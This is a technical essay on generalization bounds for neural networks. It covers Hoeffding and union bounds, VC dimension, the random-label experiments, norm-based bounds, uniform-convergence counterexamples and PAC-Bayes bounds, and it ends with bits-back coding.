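# What the Search for Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds Teaches About Formal Guarantees on AI Behavior

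## What a generalization bound claims and when it is vacuous

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on how often a trained machine-learning model will err on new data. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which studies when a pattern found in a sample will hold beyond it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis laid much of the groundwork around 1970. For a long time, the bounds for neural networks, the models behind present-day image classifiers and chatbots, were correct but vacuous, typically allowing an error rate above 100%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound in 2017, which *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists as an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers have since computed informative bounds for language models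 with billions of parameters.

The episode also interests people outside learning theory who worry about advanced AI. They would like proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and generalization bounds are among the few formal guarantees anyone has computed for large trained networks.

### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose a model $h$ assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph, and a loss function scores each answer between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). Inputs and their correct labels come from some distribution $D$. The *risk* $R(h)$ is the model's expected loss on a new example from $D$. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, the risk is the probability of a mistake. We cannot compute the risk because we do not know $D$, but we can compute the *empirical risk* $\hat R(h)$, the average loss on the $n$ examples we have. The difference $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ is the generalization gap, and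 an upper bound on the gap gives an upper bound on the risk.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) uses weather as an example. A classifier that always predicts "no rain" might be wrong on 38 of 100 recorded days, but its true error rate is unknown and could well be 50%. Inferring anything about the true rate from those 100 days requires assuming that the examples come independently from $D$. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory. It is roughly true for days that are far apart, but false for consecutive days.

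Even when examples are independent, a model's error on them can be a poor estimate of its risk if the model has already seen them. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) imagines a university with $2n$ students and a learner who sees the ID numbers of $n$ of them, picked at random, and whether each has a birthday on an odd or an even day. A model that memorizes these answers has an empirical risk of zero. But it can only guess for the students it hasn't seen, who make up at least half of the university, so its risk is at least 1/4. Any useful theorem has to distinguish between this model and one that has found a real regularity.

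### One model, chosen before the data

The easy case is a model that somebody fixed before looking at the sample. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then like $n$ flips of one biased coin, and the task is to say how far the observed frequency can fall below the bias. Hoeffding's inequality answers this. Write $Z_i$ for the risk minus the loss on example $i$, so that $Z_i$ averages zero over $D$. For any $t>0$,

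$$\Pr\big(R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)=\Pr\big(e^{t\sum_i Z_i}\ge e^{tn\varepsilon}\big)\le e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\sum_i Z_i}\big]=e^{-tn\varepsilon}\prod_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big]\le e^{-tn\varepsilon+nt^2/8}.$$

The first inequality is Markov's: a positive quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean. The equality after it, which turns the mean of a product into a product of means, is where the argument uses independence, and without independence it collapses. The last step uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Setting $t=4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If we name this probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

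$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For Langford's weather classifier, with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the square root is 0.107 (using natural logarithms), so the classifier's risk is at most 0.49 with 90% confidence.

Seldin stresses that the confidence level $1-\delta$ is a probability over the draw of the sample, not over the risk, which is a fixed number. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own sample and computed the bound at $\delta=0.05$, at most about fifty would publish a false bound, and none of those could tell from its own data that its bound was false.

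### Many candidates and a prior

Training picks $h$ by looking at the data, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. The way out is to prove the limit for every model that training could have picked, all at once. Before seeing any data, give each candidate $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. These weights are the *prior*. Then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate separately, allowing it to fail with probability $P(h)\,\delta$ instead of $\delta$. The chance that it fails for at least one candidate is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (this is the union bound), and that sum is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ simultaneously,

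$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Seldin describes $\delta$ as a "confidence budget" that the prior divides among the candidates. Dividing $\delta$ this way also works with other inequalities, since, as *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) notes, it converts any bound for fresh test data into one for training data.

The prior must be chosen before seeing the data, since Hoeffding's inequality needs a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. The choice is otherwise almost unrestricted. The prior need not express anyone's real beliefs, and the training procedure need not use it. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a badly chosen prior still gives a true bound, though a loose one. The proof also needs a list of candidates, which is not a serious restriction even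 though a network's weights are in theory real numbers. A network that runs on a computer takes up finitely many bits, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) observes, so a given architecture has only finitely many possible networks.

In the simplest prior, $M$ candidates share the weight equally and $\log 1/P(h)$ becomes $\log M$. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls this term the price of learning which of $M$ predictors is best. It grows slowly at first, as the margins for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ show:

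| Prior weight of the chosen model | $\log 1/P(h)$ | Added to the empirical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 1/20 | 3.0 | 0.017 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 0.022 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.029 |
| $2^{-1{,}000}$ | 693 | 0.187 |
| $2^{-10{,}000}$ | 6,931 | 0.589 |
| $2^{-30{,}000}$ | 20,794 | 1.020 |

Searching through a million models costs less than two percentage points more than having a single one. The lower rows are nearer to the situation of a neural network. A weight of $2^{-b}$ is what a model receives if its description takes $b$ bits in a code fixed beforehand, so one can also read the formula as Occam's razor with numbers in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, puts it this way: a short description that fits many examples is statistically meaningful. A long description might have stored the examples themselves. (PAC-Bayes bounds, which come later, replace the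 single chosen model by a distribution over models and $\log 1/P(h)$ by a measure of how far that distribution has moved from the prior.)

### The held-out test bound

The top row of the table is the case with no penalty for complexity. Someone finishes training a network and only then tests it on 10,000 labeled images that have not been used before. Because the network was fixed before the images were used, it counts as a single model with $P(h)=1$, however many parameters it has. If it gets 200 of them wrong, its empirical risk is 2%, the margin is 1.2 points, and its risk is at most 3.2% with 95% confidence. Much higher confidence requires only a somewhat larger margin, 2.6 points at $\delta$ of one in a million, but halving the margin at a given confidence takes four times as many images.

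The square-root formula is also looser than necessary when errors are rare. Langford recommends computing the tail of the binomial distribution exactly, which lowers the limit for 200 errors to about 2.25%. For a network with no errors, the limit is about $\log(1/\delta)/n$, or 0.03%, about forty times smaller than the square-root formula gives.

This guarantee holds only if the test images play no part in choosing the model. If the team compares twenty networks on those images and keeps the best, its test error tends to understate its true error. As Seldin points out, whether data counts as a test set depends on how it is used, not what it is called. The team can correct for the selection by giving the twenty candidates equal weights, as in the second row of the table, which makes the margin 1.7 points. This correction requires knowing how many candidates were compared.

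### What counts as vacuous

Suppose a network with a million 32-bit parameters, small by present standards, is trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. If the prior gives every parameter setting equal probability, $\log 1/P(h)$ is about 22 million, and the formula adds 13.6 to the empirical risk. Even if the network classifies every training image correctly, the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is below 1,360%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

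A bound like this is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but would be equally true of any other network. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the word to any trivial limit, such as an error above 100% in classification. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) proposes measuring how far a vacuous bound is from being useful by the number of examples that would make it informative. The network above would need some 11 million, but only 60,000 exist. With the existing data and no training errors, the network's description would have to shrink to 43,000 bits to bring the limit down to 50%. That is about five kilobytes, while the network's parameters fill four megabytes. Older bounds, which depend on the capacity of the whole class of networks (its VC dimension) or on the size of the weights, have a similar problem.

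Authors differ on when a bound counts as vacuous. The usual threshold is the worst possible loss, an error of 1, and a stricter one is the error of random guessing. In Seldin's birthday model, there are $2^{2n}$ ways of assigning odd and even to the students, so with equal weights the penalty is about $\sqrt{\log 2}$, or 0.83, which is below 1 but worse than tossing a coin. With many classes the two thresholds nearly coincide, and a bound can meet both while still allowing a very high error rate. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The best bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained there with a prior chosen independently of the data was 93.5%, which is nonvacuous but too weak to justify deploying a system.

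For language models, the loss is often the number of bits the model needs to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word). A bound on this loss is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts that baseline at 15.6 bits for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The paper's bound for the model was 20.1 bits with 32,000 calibration examples, which is vacuous, but 14.8 bits with 200,000, which is not.

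Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) make a more demanding comparison in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which studies language models trained further on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. The original model already solves some of the problems, so a guarantee below its accuracy would not show that the further training taught it anything that carries over to new ones. The guaranteed accuracies exceed the original model's by 9–51% and come within 6–11% of the trained models' scores. A paper that reports a nonvacuous bound may have cleared any of these thresholds, so it is worth checking which.

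### Why not just use a test set?

Langford calls the held-out test bound "essentially, perfectly tight", and it is usually the right tool for someone who only wants a number for a finished model. There are still reasons to want a bound computed from the training data.

One reason to use a training-data bound is that the network can learn from every example, whereas a test bound requires withholding some. Langford notes that for some learning problems the withheld examples make the difference between an error of 50% and none. When he compared the two approaches on a collection of standard data sets, holding out a fifth of the examples for the test bound, the training-data bound was sometimes tighter on the smaller sets. This advantage matters much less when data are plentiful. A test set also needs correct labels, and Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) observe in *Bound to Disagree* that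 unlabeled examples are much cheaper and faster to collect. A training-data bound needs no additional labels because it reuses those collected for training.

Most of the research on these bounds aims to explain why networks generalize, since a test set can show only that they do. The formula with a prior gives a small value only if the trained network fits the data and was likely, or could be described briefly, before the data arrived. A small value for a real network is therefore progress toward an explanation, because it shows that the network's simplicity is sufficient for that much generalization. Lotfi and colleagues argue on these grounds for priors that don't depend on the training data, even though priors fitted to part of the data give much tighter bounds.

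### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

A certificate such as "risk at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence" leaves out a good deal, and four questions recover most of it.

The held-out bound covers the network that will be deployed, but many training-data bounds do not. Bazinet and colleagues complain that most bounds are either vacuous for medium or large networks or apply only to a modified version of the model.

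A generalization bound usually limits an average, so a risk of 3.2% could mean that errors are spread evenly over all inputs or that the model fails completely on one rare kind of input.

A generalization bound holds for fresh draws from the distribution that supplied the sample. A guarantee for a different distribution needs data from that distribution. Zhu and colleagues show that if the model was chosen without regard to the new data, the complexity penalty drops out, which leaves essentially the held-out bound.

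Obtaining a bound can require labeled examples, computation, and some loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had to compress their models drastically to obtain their bounds, and the compressed versions kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

Bazinet and colleagues compare the main families of generalization bounds on four criteria: whether they can be computed, are nonvacuous, avoid assumptions about the model, and need no data beyond the training set. A bound that meets some of these criteria tends to fail others, and no family in their comparison, including their own, meets all four.

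## Why bounds based on capacity and weight norms failed

Giving every setting of a network's weights the same prior probability gave a guarantee of 1,360% for a small network. Counting weight settings is a crude measure of what the network could have memorized, because many settings compute the same function. The classical theory is instead based on which labelings a class of models can produce.

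### VC dimension

The *VC dimension* of a class of models, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points that are not in a row into any two groups, but they cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the VC dimension. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

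If the VC dimension $d$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the empirical risk of every model in the class differs from its risk by at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. This property is called *uniform convergence*.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained six networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and worked out the best known upper bounds on their VC dimensions:

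| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Upper bound on VC dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 26 million | 1.8% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 56 million | 1.8% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 1.5% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 1.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 1.5% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 1.3% |

Ignoring constant factors, a VC dimension of 26 million adds about 22 to the empirical risk, which allows an error rate of about 2,200%. The table's figures are only upper bounds on the VC dimension, but the guarantee would still be vacuous with sharper ones. As Dziugaite and Roy point out, the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of parameters, so the guarantee stays vacuous until there are about as many examples as parameters. With MNIST's 784-pixel images, a first layer of just 72 units already has 56,448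 weights. The VC bounds also don't track the test error, which hardly changes across the table while the bounds vary sevenfold.

### Networks that fit random labels

One might hope that VC dimension is too pessimistic because it ignores the actual inputs. *Rademacher complexity* takes them into account. Assign each training input $x_i$ a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin, and ask how well the best model in the class $\mathcal H$ matches the tosses:

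$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

A value near 0 means that no model in the class does much better than chance, and a value of 1 means that for any sequence of tosses, some model matches all of them. The complexity penalty in the resulting bound is proportional to this value.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in effect ran this test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. They then trained standard architectures with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million parameters fitted 100%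 of the random labels, just as it had fitted the true ones. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer, and the researchers did not adjust any settings. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. The Rademacher complexity of such networks must therefore be close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

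The experiment also rules out any useful bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture, the images and the training procedure, because such a bound has the same value in both CIFAR-10 runs. To hold for the run with random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points. It therefore guarantees accuracy no better than guessing for the run with true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points.

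Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the classical account cannot be saved by supposing that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. If that part were simple, the network could not have fitted the random labels, yet the same algorithm found weights that fitted them. Explicit regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, does not explain the generalization either. Inception reached almost 86% on the test images with the regularizers off, and it could still fit random labels with weight decay on, although AlexNet, another of the tested architectures, could not. These results do not contradict the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a small VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers all distributions, but a network can generalize well on one distribution without such a guarantee.

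### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

This argument doesn't apply to a bound that depends on the trained weights, because the weights differ between the two runs. Perhaps a network needs larger weights to memorize noise than to learn a real pattern. Bartlett had shown in the 1990s, for an older kind of network, that the size of the weights can matter more than their number, and many researchers returned to this idea after the random-label experiment.

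Their bounds combine the weights with the *margin*, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, state a bound by Neyshabur and colleagues as

$$R(h)\le\hat R_\gamma(h)+O\left(\frac{B\,L\sqrt{q}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}}\right).$$

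$\hat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples that the network does not classify correctly with a margin above $\gamma$, and $B$ limits the length of the inputs. The network has $L$ layers of width $q$. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$'s weights can stretch an input, and the last square root measures how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values $Z_k$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's 2017 bound has the same structure but measures this distance differently. Such bounds are small if the network separates the classes by a wide margin without stretching its inputs much.

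The product of the norms usually makes these bounds vacuous. If each of five layers can stretch an input fivefold, the product exceeds 3,000, whereas $\sqrt n$ for the whole of MNIST is about 245. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that these bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the norms grew with $n$, and the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error was 2.7 times smaller and the bound nearly five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

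Dziugaite and Roy tested a bound based on the *path norm*, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. With the usual initial weights, the bound was vacuous before training began. With initial weights 400 times smaller, it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the network was noticeably better than chance. When they penalized the path norm during training, a penalty strong enough to bring the bound below 100% left training errors of about 20% or 30%, and the bound still exceeded the 50% error of guessing. They caution that nonvacuous bounds might exist under similar assumptions.

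### A measure that shifts while the error stays put

A bound that is far too large could still help explain generalization if it were larger for networks that generalize worse. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues found that many of the quantities in these bounds are negatively correlated with generalization.

Bounds based on weight norms failed partly because different weights can compute the same function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single hidden unit, $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. Multiplying $w_1$ by 1,000 and dividing $w_2$ by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it can greatly increase a complexity measure based on the separate weights. The path norm was one of the more promising measures because it does not change under this rescaling, since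 the two factors cancel along the path.

The path norm also proved unstable when the training method changed. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing, and computed a version of the path norm that uses squared weights and is scaled by the sample size. With SGD, the measure started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to Adam, a popular variant of SGD, at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment) lowered it to around 0.1, and it no longer fell steadily. When they reduced Adam's learning rate tenfold, the measure jumped back above 100,000 for small training sets, then dropped by four orders of magnitude as the sets grew. The test error barely changed between the three setups. In another experiment, on partly randomized labels, the same change in learning rate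 reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as the labels got noisier.

Zhang and Louis acknowledge the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which function the network learns. They object to measures that change when the predictions stay essentially the same. They prove that such changes can be arbitrarily large in networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. In these networks, a suitable training schedule inflates the weights without changing the learned function at any step. A measure based on the number of parameters passed their stability tests, but only because training does not change that number.

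### A linear example where uniform convergence fails

The trouble might lie in the particular norms, in which case a better description of the networks that SGD finds would fix it. Nagarajan and Kolter set out to exclude this. They ask for the best bound that uniform convergence could possibly give: discard a fraction $\delta$ of the possible training sets, keep only the models that the algorithm returns on the remaining ones, and find the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that

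$$|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every remaining model } h \text{ and every remaining sample } S.$$

This requirement also covers pairs in which the model was trained on a different sample from $S$, and the proof exploits such a pair.

In their example, a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has two parts. The first part, $x_1=2yu$, reveals the label, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part, $x_2$, is pure noise in $D$ dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian with variance $32/D$ in each, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. The model is linear and its weights start at zero. One gradient step of size 1 per example gives

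$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y^{(i)}x_2^{(i)}.$$

On a new input, the first part contributes $w_1\cdot x_1=4y$ to the output. The new noise is nearly perpendicular to $w_2$ and adds or subtracts only about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, so the model is almost always right. On a training input, the noise is one of the terms that make up $w_2$ and adds about $32y$, so the output is about $36y$.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the model's output on each to about $4y-32y=-28y$, so the model gets every one wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this mirrored training set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Discarding a fraction $\delta\le 1/4$ of the possible training sets still leaves at least half of them together with their mirror images. Some model trained on a remaining set therefore has a risk close to 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the mirrored set,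 which also remains. The formal theorem states that if $D$ is at least of the order of both $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the true generalization gap is at most $\varepsilon$, while the best uniform bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The model generalizes well here. The proof technique fails because it requires the model to do well on a data set built from the noise in its training data, which nobody would draw by chance after training. A bound computed on held-out test data avoids the problem because the test sample is independent of the model. Setting $w_2$ to zero would also solve it, but the guarantee would then apply to a different model.

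Nagarajan and Kolter reproduced the effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network had low test error, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified all of them. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple boundary with microscopic fluctuations around the training data, and that bounds for compressed or randomly perturbed networks succeed because compression and perturbation suppress these fluctuations.

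### Replies to the linear example

The result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between risk and empirical risk in both directions. A guarantee needs only one direction, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization. It is also compatible with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, learnability concerns all distributions, while the example concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

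Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, propose checking only models that fit the sample perfectly. This excludes the mirrored data set, because the model does not fit it. For one kind of noisy linear regression, they show that this weaker requirement can explain why the smallest weights that fit the data predict well, while the two-sided requirement cannot.

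Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided version but apply it to a surrogate $Q$, a simpler model tied to the trained model $h$. The average gap then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[R(h)-\hat R(h)]=\mathbb E[R(h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(h)].$$

Uniform convergence controls the middle part, and the other two need separate arguments. In the regression example, the surrogate is the model the algorithm would have produced from noiseless labels. Nobody can compute that model from real data, so the method explains generalization when the distribution is known but does not certify a network in use. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* observes that the positive results need either a surrogate or a restricted setting.

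### No bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider bounds of any form, including those proved without uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Their first theorem concerns bounds computed from only the model class, the training set and the trained model. If the class has a large VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, no such bound can be accurate to within about 1/8 on more than about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

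Seldin's university from the previous section shows why. Suppose the learner hands in a complete list that agrees with the sample. The list may be a copy of the registrar's file, which has a risk of 0, or the learner may have guessed the unseen half, which gives a risk of about 1/4. Someone who sees only the list and the sample cannot tell which happened, so any estimate they give of the risk will be off by at least about 1/8 in one of the two cases. The theorem assumes that some model in the class labels every input correctly, that the learner fits all its training data, and that every labeling of the inputs is equally likely.

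Knowing the algorithm does not always make a tight bound possible. Roughly, the second theorem is that if an algorithm learns some of the possible functions well, and small samples from these look much like samples from functions it cannot learn, then no bound for that algorithm is tight on all the possible functions. For a family of arithmetic functions with 11 possible outputs, Gastpar and colleagues show that nobody can estimate the risk of certain natural algorithms to within 0.45 with a probability above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

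The weak point is the assumption that every labeling is equally likely, which does not hold for real photographs. Gastpar and colleagues also accept that others may reject their definition of overparameterization or doubt that uniform tightness matters. Uniform tightness matters little for a guarantee, because someone certifying a particular network needs a bound that is always true and happens to be small in that case, even if it is uselessly large for other data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that authors state the distributions or the kind of algorithm for which they expect a bound to be tight. A bound can be nonvacuous without being uniformly tight. Dziugaite and Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds between 16% and 23% for randomly perturbed versions of their six MNIST networks with the true labels, although the same method gives a vacuous bound when the labels are random.

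## Posterior tuning: bounding the error of a randomly perturbed network

The bounds of 16% to 22% that Dziugaite and Roy computed apply to *stochastic networks*, which draw their weights afresh from a probability distribution for every prediction. This randomness changes what the complexity penalty measures. For a single model, the penalty depends on $\log 1/P(h)$, which is infinite under a continuous prior because any exact setting of the weights has probability zero. Rounding the weights makes the penalty finite, but still far too large. If every setting in some region of weight space classifies the data about equally well, a stochastic network can draw from the whole region, and the penalty can depend on the region's prior probability.

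### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The PAC-Bayes theorem makes this precise. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) In place of a single model it has a distribution $Q$ over models, the *posterior*, which may depend on the data in any way at all. Let $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ be the average empirical risk and the average risk of models drawn from $Q$. The *KL divergence* measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior $P$, and a two-outcome version of it, written in small letters, compares two error rates:

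$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\Big[\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If $Q$ equals $P$, the KL divergence is zero. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability $v$, the divergence is $\log(1/v)$, which is the familiar $\log(1/P(h))$ when the region is a single model $h$.

Langford and Seeger proved the small-kl form of the theorem in 2001, and Alquier gives it with a constant that Maurer later improved. For a prior fixed before seeing the data and a loss of 0 or 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ simultaneously,

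$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The resulting limit on $R(Q)$ is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|p)\le c$, where $c$ is the right-hand side of the bound. This $p$ has no simple formula, but a computer can find it in a few steps. Because $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ is at least $2(q-p)^2$, the limit never exceeds $\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{c/2}$, which is the square-root form of the earlier bounds. When errors are rare, it is much smaller than the square-root bound. With no errors and $c=0.01$, for example, the limit is about 1%, while the square-root bound is about 7%.

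The proof has the same ingredients as the bound for a single model, plus one new inequality. Take a model $h$ chosen before the data. Its empirical risk is rarely far from its risk, and Maurer showed that

$$\mathbb E_S\big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\big]\le 2\sqrt n,$$

where the average is over possible samples $S$. Now average both sides over models drawn from $P$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places. Markov's inequality then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

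$$\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\big]\le\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

This statement concerns the prior, and the theorem concerns the posterior. The step from one to the other is a *change of measure*, which Alquier credits in its general form to Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $\varphi$ and any distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

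Setting $\varphi(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$ and dividing by $n$ gives the right-hand side of the theorem. The left-hand side follows because kl is convex, so the kl of the averages is at most the average kl.

The bound can fail only if the sample violates the inequality in the Markov step, which does not involve $Q$. Otherwise, the bound holds for every $Q$ at once. Someone can therefore try millions of posteriors and keep the one with the lowest bound, without adding a penalty to the bound for the search.

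### Why a wide region is cheap to describe

For neural networks, the usual choice for both distributions is Gaussian. Let the prior have mean $w_0$ and the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight, and let the posterior have mean $w$ and a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight. The KL divergence is then a sum over the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_i\Big[\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1+\log\frac{\lambda}{s_i}+\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\lambda}\Big].$$

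The last term grows as a weight moves away from its prior mean, and the other three together grow as the weight must be set more precisely. A weight that stays at its prior mean and tolerates as much noise as the prior contains adds nothing. If it tolerates only half as much noise (measured by the standard deviation), it adds 0.32 nats, and if it must be accurate to a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, it adds 4.1 nats. For a network with 471,000 weights trained on 55,000 examples, 0.32 nats per weight would leave an error limit of 93% even if the network made no training errors. A useful bound therefore requires that the great majority of weights have little effect on the network's performance.

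Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, reached the same expression by asking how many bits it takes to send a network. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender transmits the weights and then a correction for each of the network's mistakes. They argue that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs it must reproduce.

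Sending a noisy weight seems to cost more than sending a precise one, since it has a variance as well as a mean. Hinton and van Camp's "bits back" argument shows that it costs less. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from $Q$, and sends that value in a code based on $P$, which is expensive. After receiving the corrections too, the receiver knows all the correct outputs, so it can run the same learning algorithm and obtain $Q$. From $Q$ and the precise value, it can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have also reached the receiver, so they count as a refund. The average cost minus the refund is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, however finely the sender rounds the value. (Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this kind of coding back to Wallace in 1990.)

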